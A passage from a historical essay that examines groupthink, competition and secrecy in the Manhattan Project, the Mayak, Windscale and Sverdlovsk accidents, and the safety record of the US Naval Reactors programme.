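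In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, Rotblat says he decided in October 1944 to leave the project, after James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him that according to intelligence reports the Germans were not working on a bomb. His decision came a month before the Alsos Mission's finds at Strasbourg, and more than two years after Germany had decided against a full industrial effort. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

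Rotblat says that his colleagues did not have the information he had from Chadwick, so he may not have been the one person who resisted a group delusion. They could have made the same inference from the size of the project, but only as a suspicion. Ignorance therefore partly explains why people stayed that winter, but it is not a good explanation for why they stayed after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

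Rotblat learned of several other reasons from conversations before and after he left. The most common was scientific curiosity. People wanted to find out whether their predictions were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Rotblat adds that Japan's cruelty to prisoners of war changed many people's views. Some colleagues agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

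Rotblat was recalling other people's motives some forty years later, and he was hardly neutral. But if he is roughly right, these scientists did the same thing for different reasons, rather than talking themselves into a shared view. One of those reasons, fear for their careers, is the kind of outside pressure that Janis excluded from groupthink.

Security officers also made sure that Rotblat's departure did not start an argument. When he asked to leave, they produced a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily disproved them, but the officers still forbade him to tell anyone his real reason for leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. His colleagues therefore never heard the clearest objection that anyone at Los Alamos had made. They may well have thought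 that everyone agreed, but the reason was an order rather than a desire for harmony.

### Wilson's meeting

Robert Wilson, who headed the research division at Los Alamos, tried to raise the question openly. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, he recalls putting up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. He thought this was probably between January and April 1945. Oppenheimer warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers. Wilson held it anyway, and about twenty people gathered in a laboratory building to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

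Oppenheimer came too, and according to Wilson he dominated the discussion. He pointed out that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to organise the United Nations. The scientists worried that the Army would try to keep the bomb secret after the war, and that governments would therefore plan the peace without knowing about it. They agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it. Wilson later called this argument a "rationalization".

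The meeting is the best evidence of groupthink at Los Alamos. An isolated group followed a forceful leader to a conclusion that conveniently required everyone to carry on with their work. The argument also made the San Francisco conference a deadline, but the conference ended on 26 June, three weeks before the first test, and the work continued anyway.

On the other hand, Wilson did hold his meeting, and the people there discussed whether to continue. Their argument was also reasonable, since governments could hardly agree to control a weapon they had never heard of.

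Rotblat remembers that about twenty people would meet in the evenings to discuss politics, including what to do with Germany after the war, but that they mostly avoided discussing the bomb. This looks like self-censorship, though the security rules gave them a simpler reason to be careful.

Wilson, who had been a pacifist before the war, refused to do any more secret work after it. He also had a more specific regret about safety. In late 1944 a group at Los Alamos began stacking small cubes of a uranium compound to see how close they could get to a chain reaction. Wilson says in *A Reluctant Division Leader* that the group decided to rely on their wits instead of elaborate safety devices. He objected forcefully, then let the matter drop because they were not in his division.

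A few months later, Wilson was helping one of these physicists when he noticed that the neutron counter, which should have warned them of danger, was silent because its power supply was off. When they switched it on, the counter "started blazing away", and a few more cubes could have made the stack lethal. Wilson complained to the physicist's group leader, then to the division leader, and finally to Oppenheimer. But everyone was extremely busy, and Wilson returned to the Trinity site the next day as scheduled.

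Wilson came to believe that he might have saved two lives if he had stayed to pursue the matter. He presumably meant Daghlian and Slotin, who died in similar experiments. He may have been too hard on himself, because Slotin went on working by hand even after Daghlian's death. The group's confidence resembles the illusion of invulnerability on Janis's list of groupthink symptoms. But Wilson did complain to the laboratory's top leadership. Haste and the habit of leaving each division to manage its own safety seem to explain better than groupthink why nothing came of his complaint.

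### Dissent in Chicago

Scientists objected most at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had largely finished its part of the project. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton briefed his Chicago staff the next day. Gosling reports that Compton wanted scientists to play a large part in such decisions, and that his briefing prompted a flurry of activity.

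Seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, quickly wrote the *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), better known as the Franck Report. They argued that the bomb could not remain an American secret for more than a few years, because scientists in other countries already knew the basic facts. They also argued that once the United States revealed the bomb, an arms race was certain unless there was effective international control. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that they wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city.

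The Interim Committee's scientific panel consisted of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. In its reply (Atomic Archive's *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*), the panel acknowledged that scientists disagreed, but said it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The four men could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war, and said they had no special competence in political or military problems. The Interim Committee confirmed its decision on 21 June.

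In July Compton had Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, poll 150 of the Chicago scientists. Their answers were:

| Preferred course | Votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring a quick surrender with few American losses | 23 |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then another chance to surrender | 39 |
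| Give a public demonstration but make no military use of the bomb | 16 |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in the war | 3 |

Only 15% chose the first option. But the most popular answer, with 46%, was ambiguous because a "military demonstration" could mean bombing either a remote base or a city, so officials could read the poll as support for what they already planned. Szilard's petition that month was clearer, but it went through official channels and apparently never reached Truman.

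The Chicago scientists clearly did not share an illusion of unanimity. They had more time to think than their colleagues at Los Alamos, who were rushing to prepare the test. Their director also encouraged discussion, whereas Oppenheimer had tried to discourage Wilson's meeting. Janis's theory would give more weight to the difference in leadership, which is one of its better-supported conditions. But workload alone might explain the contrast, and two laboratories are too few to separate the two causes.

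The Chicago objections were also mainly about using the bomb and about the arms race that would follow, so they are weaker evidence about how freely scientists could question the dangers of building and testing it.

### The hydrogen bomb

The decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb is a useful comparison because the government's own advisers argued against it. After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, Edward Teller and others called for a crash programme to build the bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of them met on 29 and 30 October and heard from several outsiders, including Bethe, the diplomat George Kennan and General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

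All eight opposed a crash programme. Six thought the United States should never build the weapon, while Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join in renouncing it. Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950.

The government's most senior scientific advisers objected in writing before the president decided, so suppressed dissent cannot explain that decision. He overruled them mainly because he and his other advisers were more worried that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb first. Secrecy limited the debate because the committee could not publish its arguments or seek public support, but officials could still hear those arguments.

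The committee also shows a weakness in how people use Janis's theory. It was a small group that met in secret under a naturally dominant chairman and made a unanimous recommendation, so someone who disliked its advice could easily have called it groupthink. The outside witnesses and the separate opinion from Fermi and Rabi count against that diagnosis. Even if a programme did suffer from groupthink, that would not show it took too much risk, because groupthink can make a group too cautious as well as too bold.

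### Rival explanations

Several other explanations could account for why so few scientists at Los Alamos wanted to stop. They overlap, but each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Groupthink | People lose their doubts as they talk to colleagues, especially under a forceful leader |
| Momentum from sunk effort | People become more reluctant to stop as the work nears completion, and dissent appears first where the work is finished |
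| Motivated reasoning | People's reasons change but their conclusion does not, even when they think alone |
| Obedience | People disagree privately but continue because someone in authority tells them to |
| Selection of believers | Doubters never join, so there is little disagreement to suppress |
| Secrecy | Doubters exist but cannot find each other, and they speak out once the secret is public |

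Momentum is the explanation that best fits where and when people objected. Dissent was strongest in Chicago and weakest at Los Alamos as the test approached. Scientific curiosity would predict the same pattern, since someone who has spent two years on a calculation naturally wants to see the result. Momentum is less useful for explaining why the United States decided in 1950 to expand work on a weapon in which it had invested comparatively little.

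Motivated reasoning explains why the justification moved from Germany to Japan and the United Nations while the work stayed the same, but groupthink predicts this too. To tell them apart, historians would need to know what people thought before they discussed the matter with colleagues, and few people wrote that down. The new justification may also have been a good one, since people were still dying in the war with Japan.

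Obedience explains the behaviour of the project's soldiers better than that of its scientists. Wilson ignored Oppenheimer's warning, and Rotblat was able to leave, though security officers made leaving unpleasant. Many scientists did let officials decide how to use the bomb, but mostly because they thought the decision was not theirs to make, rather than because somebody had ordered them to keep quiet.

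Selection probably mattered at the start. Rotblat's former professor in Poland, for example, told him in 1939 that he would not work on such a weapon himself. But many scientists joined because they feared Germany, and a group selected for that fear should have been unusually ready to stop once the fear had gone. The leading scientists also did not support every new weapon. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported using the atomic bomb in 1945 but opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

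Secrecy is the best explanation for why the dissenters remained isolated. Rotblat could not give his reasons. Wilson heard people discussing a demonstration on his roughly monthly trips to Chicago as a courier, but he did not know that they had sent the government a formal proposal. After the war, Rotblat helped found an association of British atomic scientists and organised a travelling exhibition on the dangers and benefits of nuclear energy, as one would expect if secrecy had silenced people who already had doubts.

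Secrecy partly overlaps with groupthink as an explanation, because it insulates a group from outsiders, which is one of Janis's conditions for groupthink. The difference is whether people had stopped doubting or still had doubts but nobody to tell. Rotblat plainly still had doubts. The people at Wilson's meeting are harder to judge, because they arrived with a serious question and left in agreement.

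Groupthink therefore probably explains something about that meeting, and perhaps the reluctance to discuss the bomb on other evenings. It does not fit the work on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, because Teller's colleagues took his question seriously. Groupthink among the scientists at Los Alamos also explains little about why the project continued, because Groves and his superiors made that decision. They knew about the finds at Strasbourg months before Germany surrendered. If Wilson's meeting had concluded that the bomb was no longer necessary, the twenty people there could have protested in secret or resigned, but they could not have stopped the project.

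## Did the Soviet and British programmes repeat the pattern?

The Manhattan Project's physicists answered their most serious question correctly, so their case is a poor guide to what happens when a hurried, secret programme gets something badly wrong. Three later programmes had serious accidents that affected people living nearby. Two made plutonium, at Mayak in the Soviet Union and Windscale in England. The third was a Soviet biological weapons programme with a laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk.

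Competition and secrecy can do different kinds of damage, but their effects are hard to separate when a government keeps a secret because it has a rival. Secrecy can also continue after an accident and let managers avoid explaining their decisions.

### Waste in the Techa

After Hiroshima, Stalin wanted a bomb as soon as possible. He put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge, and Beria had the Mayak works built in the southern Urals in about three years. Mayak began operating in 1948.

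Its own employees suffered first. According to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*, they received an average external dose of around 200 milligrays (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or more, until 1953. In recent decades the average has been no more than 5. Some workers accumulated up to 10,000 milligrays over the years, enough to kill almost anyone who received it all at once. Workers also inhaled plutonium, mostly between 1949 and 1958, when they had no personal respirators.

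Mayak's managers must have known most of this, because the works monitored its employees' exposure from the start, but they carried on. The officers in charge at Oak Ridge had not understood the danger of uranium in water, and they acted once Segrè explained it.

From 1949 the works also emptied liquid waste into the Techa, a small river. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* gives a total of 76 million cubic metres, containing about 10¹⁷ becquerels of radioactivity. About 95% of the radioactivity went into the river between March 1950 and November 1951, an average of roughly 150 trillion becquerels a day.

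*Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* reports that 41 villages with 23,500 inhabitants lay downstream, and puts the number of people exposed along the river at 28,000. Most of the villages had fewer than 500 people, and about a quarter of those exposed were Tatars and Bashkirs. The villagers drank the river water and cooked with it.

The Soviet Union broke the American monopoly when it tested its first bomb in August 1949, and nearly all of the radioactivity went into the river after that, so competition is not a simple explanation for the dumping. The country was by then competing over the size of its arsenal, which may have been reason enough to keep the works running. The haste of the first three years probably also had a delayed effect, because a factory built in a hurry without enough room for its waste still has to deal with that waste after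 the deadline has passed.

Secrecy took away the villagers' simplest protection, though it didn't make anyone pour waste into the river. If they had known about the waste, they could have dug wells or at least kept their children away from the water. They could also have complained to Beria's organisation, though that would have taken courage.

The Techa case only partly supports the argument that secret programmes misjudge their own dangers. Mayak's managers may well have underestimated the harm to the villages, since nobody had much experience of living beside a radioactive river. But they knew they were putting radioactive waste into drinking water. Better calculations alone would not have helped the villagers, who needed someone with the power to object to the dumping.

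### The tank explosion

On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid waste at Mayak exploded after its cooling system failed. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* puts the release at about 740 quadrillion becquerels, roughly seven times what the plant had discharged into the Techa. Most of the radioactivity was short-lived, but it contaminated a strip of land extending about 300 kilometres to the north-east.

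The authorities evacuated the worst-affected settlements within ten days. Estimated external doses there were 650 to 1,300 milligrays, as much as an early Mayak worker received over several years. People living 35 to 55 kilometres from the tank waited up to 250 days to be evacuated and received 50 to 270 milligrays. About 10,000 people left their homes in all, according to IOP Publishing's *journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*.

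The explosion is weaker evidence about competition than the dumping is. The works had been running for nine years, and any chemical plant might have a broken cooling system. Secrecy doesn't explain the fault either, though an outside inspector might have asked how the operators would know if the cooling stopped.

Mayak's later waste problems followed a similar pattern. After 1951 the works sent much of its waste to Karachay, a small lake, instead of the river Techa. This protected the villages along the river for a while, but in 1967 the lake partly dried out and the wind spread contaminated sediment over 1,800 square kilometres.

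### What the CIA did not publish

The Soviet government did not officially acknowledge the explosion until 1989. The CIA had received reports of a nuclear accident in the Urals by about 1960 but did not publish them.

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, made the explosion public in 1976 when he mentioned it in *New Scientist*, apparently assuming that Western experts already knew. The chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority publicly dismissed the idea. The following year, after a Freedom of Information Act request, the CIA released some of its files, which supported Medvedev's account. He later reconstructed much of what had happened from papers in Soviet scientific journals. Soviet ecologists had described the effects of radioactivity on fish, trees and soil without saying where the contamination came from, and Medvedev worked out the region partly from the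 species they had studied.

Nobody has established why the CIA kept quiet about the accident. It may have wanted to protect its sources, and its early reports were vague. Critics suspect that it also wanted to protect public confidence in American nuclear power. Its silence helped to hide an accident that would have embarrassed a rival. Engineers in other countries that were storing similar waste went without a useful warning for almost twenty years.

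### Britain builds its own

British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and their government expected the partnership to continue, but the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended it. Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the act made passing on "restricted data", which included civilian information, punishable by death. Britain decided to make its own bomb, partly for defence and partly to remain a great power. Its leaders also hoped to win back American cooperation by showing that they had something to offer.

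Britain worked very quickly, even though the Americans had already won the race to be first and the Soviets soon came second. *Tom Tuohy, the man who saved Cumbria* (Lowry, 2017) reproduces an editorial from the *Journal of Radiological Protection* that gives the dates. Construction at Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast, began in September 1947. The first of two plutonium reactors, known as piles, was running by October 1950, and Britain exploded a bomb containing its plutonium in October 1952.

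The designers chose to cool the piles with air partly for safety, but they did not understand the fire risk this created, and the air later allowed a fire to spread. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025), the government realised that a water-cooled reactor would need a large empty zone around it in case the water stopped flowing, and the site was too small. Using a remote site in the Scottish Highlands might have delayed the project by two years, so air cooling also offered a way to build faster.

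Another early decision counts against the claim that hurried programmes neglect precautions. In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at the Harwell research laboratory, calculated what would happen if a pile caught fire and the cooling air carried radioactive material up the chimney. The chairman of the design committee told him not to be silly, since nobody could filter two tons of air a second. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Price took his worry to his superiors. John Cockcroft, Harwell's director, returned from a trip to the United States convinced that the piles needed filters. Construction of the chimneys was already well advanced, so the builders had to put the filters at the top. Colleagues called them "Cockcroft's follies". During the 1957 fire the filters caught much of the radioactive dust, although a great deal of iodine escaped.

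A junior scientist's warning led to an expensive change in a project that was short of time. It helped that his director was sympathetic and had learned something from the Americans despite the 1946 act.

### More from the same reactors

The fuel went into the piles in aluminium cartridges with fins that carried heat into the air. In 1950 the staff found that Pile No. 1 would work better with less metal to absorb neutrons. There was no time to send the cartridges back to the factory in Lancashire, so workers trimmed the fins by hand at the pile. Lorna Arnold, the official historian of the British nuclear programme, recorded that they clipped a million fins in three weeks. The trimming is good evidence of hurry but not of recklessness, because the trimmed cartridges worked.

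The demands grew after the government decided in the mid-1950s to build a hydrogen bomb. A possible international ban on testing, meant to restrain the competition, gave Britain a reason to hurry because it had to succeed before the ban arrived. The weapon needed tritium, and there was no time to build a new reactor for it, so staff put cartridges for making tritium into the existing piles, alongside others that made polonium for bomb triggers. After disappointing tests in 1957, the government wanted far more tritium. By some accounts, engineers enlarged the contents of the cartridges and reduced the fins again, and managers overrode warnings from technical staff.

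If those accounts are right, this is the clearest case of competition reducing safety in the British programme. The changes also moved the hottest part of the pile, but the thermometers stayed where the original designers had thought they were needed.

The graphite in the Windscale piles also stored energy, because neutrons knocked its carbon atoms out of position, and it could release this energy suddenly as heat. The physicist Eugene Wigner had predicted the effect while working on the Manhattan Project, so the stored energy is called Wigner energy. The first release surprised the operators, who then learned to heat the graphite deliberately from time to time so that the atoms moved back into place and the energy came out gradually.

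How much the Americans had told the British about Wigner energy is disputed. Some accounts say they had warned of the problem, and even of a fire. But a general warning is much less useful than years of measurements, and it may not have reached the people operating the Windscale piles. American secrecy probably left Britain with less knowledge than it needed. It is less clear that this knowledge would have prevented the 1957 fire, because the operators had already been releasing Wigner energy for several years.

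### The fire

The staff began another release in Pile No. 1 on 7 October 1957. It seemed to be dying away in most of the pile, so the next day they used the nuclear reaction to heat the pile a second time. Parts of the pile were still getting hotter, but the instruments did not show this clearly. On 10 October the staff discovered the fuel was on fire.

Tom Tuohy, the deputy manager, climbed to the top of the pile and judged that about 120 fuel channels were burning. Men tried to push the burning cartridges out with steel rods, but the cartridges had distorted in the heat and stuck. Carbon dioxide did not help. The remaining option was water, which might have caused an explosion. On the morning of 11 October, Tuohy had the hoses turned on, then shut off the fans and watched the fire die.

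The release included about 1,800 trillion becquerels of radioactive iodine, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*. That equals about twelve days of peak discharges into the Techa, though the substances and their potential harm differed. Iodine gets into milk and collects in children's thyroid glands. Officials first banned milk from 17 farms and later from an area of 500 square kilometres, which they did not evacuate. The Atomic Energy Authority paid the farmers £60,000.

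The government's radiation advisers later estimated that about 100 people had probably died of cancer over 40 to 50 years as a result. *Airborne Radioiodine* reports that long-term studies found no statistically significant rise in thyroid cancer among those most exposed. Both findings could be true because 100 deaths from several kinds of cancer, spread over a large population and half a century, would be almost impossible to detect.

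### Penney's report

Within days of the fire, the Atomic Energy Authority asked William Penney, who led the British bomb designers, to investigate. He was hardly independent, since his group used Windscale's plutonium. Yet his board of five interviewed 37 people, examined 73 exhibits and delivered a frank report on 26 October. The board blamed the second heating, applied "too soon and too rapidly", and praised the staff's firefighting, but strongly criticised the organisation. David Mosey, a nuclear safety specialist who later studied the accident, found that the only written guidance for the person in charge of the release was a memo of fewer than a hundred words.

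The Atomic Energy Authority wanted to publish the report in full, but the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, refused. He praised its "scrupulous honesty" but thought it would shake public confidence. He was also about to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared the fire would help the Americans who opposed it. In the interview *No stranger to fall-out* (Barnaby, 1998), Arnold recalled finding Macmillan's copy in the files. His private secretary had advised him that it was too technical to be worth reading, but Macmillan had annotated every page in red.

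The government published a shorter account on 8 November, the day Britain first successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. It was largely accurate about the fire, but it blamed faulty judgement by the operators and inadequate instruments, and assured readers that such an accident could not happen in the newer reactors. Arnold thought blaming the operators was deeply unfair. She called the fire "an accident waiting to happen" and concluded that its precise cause was still unknown. A tritium cartridge may have started it rather than a uranium one.

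Macmillan hid the report because he wanted a partnership with the United States, and the same aim was one of the reasons Britain had worked so fast. He got the agreement in 1958, but Arnold credits it largely to the success of the British hydrogen bomb, so hiding the report may have gained him very little.

The harm done by concealing Penney's report on the fire is easier to identify. Christopher Hinton had directed the building of Windscale and by 1957 ran the electricity industry, which was about to operate nuclear reactors of its own. He was not allowed to see the report either. But the fire led directly to a nuclear inspectorate, and one of its first inspectors was Ronald Gausden, who had managed the piles. The government therefore acted on some of the lessons while still keeping the report secret. The report became public in January 1988, and the *Journal of Radiological Protection*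 printed it as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017).

### A rival that had stopped

In November 1969 President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons and ordered the stockpile destroyed. In April 1972 he signed an international convention banning such weapons, and it took effect in March 1975, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme.

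Some of the people running that programme seem to have believed the Americans were lying. Ken Alibek, a senior official who later emigrated to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had dismissed Nixon's announcement as a trick. He changed his mind only after visiting abandoned American facilities with an official delegation in 1991. Alibek had reasons to present his mistake as sincere, but his account fits Belfield's suspicion that the Soviets misread the Americans much as the Americans had misread them over missiles.

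The Soviet belief that the United States was still secretly developing biological weapons was wrong but understandable. Nixon had kept defensive research, which can look very similar to offensive work from outside, and the Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspections. A government that was itself cheating would also find it natural to assume that others were. Some historians add that American intelligence made things worse by using double agents to feed the Soviet Union false reports of secret weapons work, though it is unclear how much effect these reports had.

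Less charitably, Soviet military leaders may have realised that the Americans had stopped, and seen a chance to have a weapon that nobody else had. The people employed in the programme also had careers to protect. Either a perceived race or opportunism would explain the expansion, so we can't infer from it how many Soviet officials believed in an American programme. The expansion does show that openness may fail to calm a rival. Nixon announced his decision publicly, but the Soviet Union had no reliable way to check it.

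### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Most of them had inhaled it, which very rarely happens in nature. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

The number of victims is therefore uncertain. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites Soviet reports of 96 cases and 66 deaths, and witness estimates of about 105 deaths. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths.

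American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB. The team also interviewed the victims' families to find out where each victim had been.

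The team published its findings in *Science* in 1994. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the laboratory to the edge of the city, and farm animals had died of anthrax further south along the same line. The zone matched the direction of the wind on a day shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would not have made people ill along the path of the wind. Meselson and his colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from the laboratory into the air, and they documented at least 66 deaths.

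The immediate cause seems to have been ordinary. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, someone had removed a filter for cleaning, and a miscommunication led to the release. Nothing suggests that a deadline was responsible, and competition contributed mainly by helping to keep the programme going.

Secrecy played a larger role than at Windscale. The laboratory was doing work that a treaty prohibited, so its managers could hardly invite outside inspectors or discuss accidents with colleagues abroad. After the accident, the authorities needed a false explanation as well as silence. Officials warned the public about meat while doctors were treating an airborne disease. The false explanation also misled foreign scientists, including some who were well qualified to judge it.

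### Other explanations

Poor technology partly explains the missing precautions in all three cases. Mayak's early workers had no respirators, and nobody in 1947 knew how graphite would behave after years in a reactor. But some of the missing precautions were cheap and simple. Even with the technology they had, the Soviet authorities could have told villagers what was in the river, and Windscale's managers could have written a longer memo.

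Authoritarian rule, rather than competition or secrecy, might explain the Soviet accidents. Britain is a useful test because it had elections, newspapers and an opposition in Parliament.

| Accident | What officials first told the public | When they released a full account or admitted the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mayak explosion, September 1957 | Nothing | 1989, after 32 years |
| Windscale fire, October 1957 | A partial account, within a month | 1988, after 30 years |
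| Sverdlovsk release, April 1979 | A false explanation | 1992, when President Yeltsin blamed the military, after 13 years |

The last column understates the difference between Britain and the Soviet Union. In Britain, newspapers reported the fire at once, officials stopped the sale of contaminated milk, and the government created an inspectorate. People along the Techa kept using the river while radioactivity poured into it for almost two years. Democracy evidently allowed people outside the programme to protect themselves much sooner.

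Democracy made less difference to what happened inside the British programme. Managers worked under deadlines and accepted poor instruments, and the prime minister withheld the investigation report from people who could have used it. Even the protection of outsiders may depend on whether a programme's existence is public. Windscale was well known. Its chimneys were visible for miles, and its manager used to explain the work at local meetings. The United States was also a democracy, but nobody warned the people living near the Trinity test, which was secret.

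Ordinary industrial negligence is a stronger rival explanation. A failed cooling system, a missing filter and inadequate instructions could all cause accidents in a factory with no competitor and nothing to hide. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events* also lists many accidents in ordinary scientific research. Negligence is probably the best explanation for how the Mayak explosion and the Sverdlovsk release began. It is less convincing for Windscale, where demand for tritium changed how the piles operated. It does not explain the contamination of the Techa, because the works discharged that waste on purpose.

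These three programmes, like the Bravo and Starfish tests, are well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how much competition and secrecy add to ordinary negligence. Accidents in other secret programmes may still be hidden. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events* describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme since 1975, but considers it nearly certain that there were others.

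## What has helped secret or hurried programmes judge risk better?

Mayak, Windscale and Sverdlovsk show more about what went wrong than about what might have prevented it. Some other secret or hurried programmes did better, or improved after a disaster.

### Rickover's reactors

The United States Navy began its nuclear propulsion programme in 1948. Its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955, about three years before the first Soviet one. The technology was secret, and both countries wanted it badly.

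Naval Reactors, formally the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, has never reported a reactor accident. By December 2024 it was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years, each equal to one reactor operating for one year (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). Its ships have travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026).

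Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the programme and ran it for 34 years. Two months after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station, Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, told a House subcommittee that he wanted one person to be responsible for everything. He therefore held a single position covering both the Navy's part of the work and the Atomic Energy Commission's. Elsewhere in the Navy, five or six admirals might each run part of a programme, and Rickover thought this meant nobody was really responsible. Work had also been divided at wartime Oak Ridge, where the people who understood the danger of uranium in water and the people who handled it worked in separate compartments.

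Rickover also wanted engineers to make the decisions. He turned good engineers into managers, and about a quarter of those at his headquarters had been in the programme for more than twenty years. They designed for the worst credible conditions rather than average ones, and built a working version of a ship's reactor on land to test it first. When people pressed Rickover to make submarines lighter by removing radiation shielding, he refused. Removing 100 tons of shielding from a typical submarine would have made it only 2% lighter but exposed the crew to ten times as much radiation.

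New operators spent six months in a classroom and then trained on a working reactor on land before they joined a ship. Rickover personally interviewed the officers who applied. The captain of each nuclear ship had to write to him periodically about problems with its propulsion plant, so he heard about them directly and could order changes. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*, little has been published about the selection and training, and most of it is testimony to Congress.

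Rickover also warned against hoping that things would work out despite the evidence, especially after putting a lot of time and energy into a project. Ord feared the same motivated thinking in the wartime physicists. Rickover said he had stopped work several times to redesign or rebuild equipment.

Concentrating so much authority in one person is risky because nobody inside the programme can easily correct him. When Argonne National Laboratory would not accept Naval Reactors' technical authority, Rickover gradually moved Argonne's submarine work to a new laboratory run by Westinghouse. The Naval Submarine League adds that Argonne lacked the industrial experience for the job, so the move may have been the right decision. But a less competent director could have used the same power to get rid of people who were right.

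### How independent is the record?

Naval Reactors produces most of the evidence about its own safety. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) is its latest account of staff exposure to radiation. Mueller, Caskey and Tyson all work for the programme, and its director, Admiral Houston, approved the report. Houston has told a Senate subcommittee that oversight of the programme is "transparent", but much of it is internal.

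The main outside check came from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. After allegations of unsafe conditions, GAO (1991) examined the programme's two laboratories and its land-based reactors, and found no basis for the allegations. Its auditors had full access to information. They also wrote to more than 4,000 people at one laboratory, inviting them to get in touch after work or at weekends.

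GAO read over 1,700 of more than 12,000 incident reports, including all those since 1983 that Naval Reactors considered slightly more significant than the rest. Most described trivial problems, such as blown fuses and loose wires. In one, a trainee removed the wrong fuses and the reactor shut itself down. These reports are good evidence that staff reported small mistakes, which is hard to get people to do when they fear punishment.

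GAO's review did not cover reactors at sea. The land reactors were small, seldom ran at full power during training, and had accumulated only 247 reactor-years. GAO counted an accident as significant only if it damaged the fuel. It also relied on a single in-house nuclear engineer to assess the designs.

Rickover told Congress that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, independently reviewed the safety of his ships. GAO found that Naval Reactors was legally exempt from the commission's review and sought its advice on land reactors voluntarily. That advice led to changes, including modifications to one reactor that might have released too much radiation in an accident, but Naval Reactors was free to stop asking for it.

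"No reactor accident" is also a narrow claim. In April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people on board. In the usual account, seawater burst in, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lacked the power to reach the surface. The programme can leave the *Thresher* out of its accident record because the reactor did not cause the flooding, although the loss of power may have helped to sink the submarine.

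Naval Reactors' record of no accidents in 7,600 reactor-years lets us be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about one in 2,500 reactor-years. At that upper limit, a fleet of 97 reactors would have an accident about every 26 years on average. The record is good evidence that Naval Reactors operates a familiar machine carefully, but it does not establish how well the programme would judge a danger nobody had met before.

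Naval Reactors still contrasts sharply with other secret work. In the 1980s GAO told the Senate that it had issued more than 20 reports on the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons plants, describing various unresolved safety and environmental problems. Naval Reactors was also secretive and belonged partly to the same department, so secrecy alone cannot explain the plants' problems.

### Spare channels at Hanford

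Rickover argued that designers have to leave a margin from the start for effects they cannot foresee. The Manhattan Project had already benefited from such a margin.

The physicists who designed the plutonium reactors at Hanford wanted about 1,500 channels for uranium fuel. Engineers at DuPont, the chemical company that built the plant, insisted on 2,004, which some of the physicists thought excessive. In September 1944 the first reactor ran for a few hours, then gradually lost power until it stopped. It restarted the next day and faded again. The physicists worked out that fission was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons extremely well and decays with a half-life of about nine hours. The engineers loaded fuel into the spare channels, which supplied enough extra neutrons to overcome the absorption.

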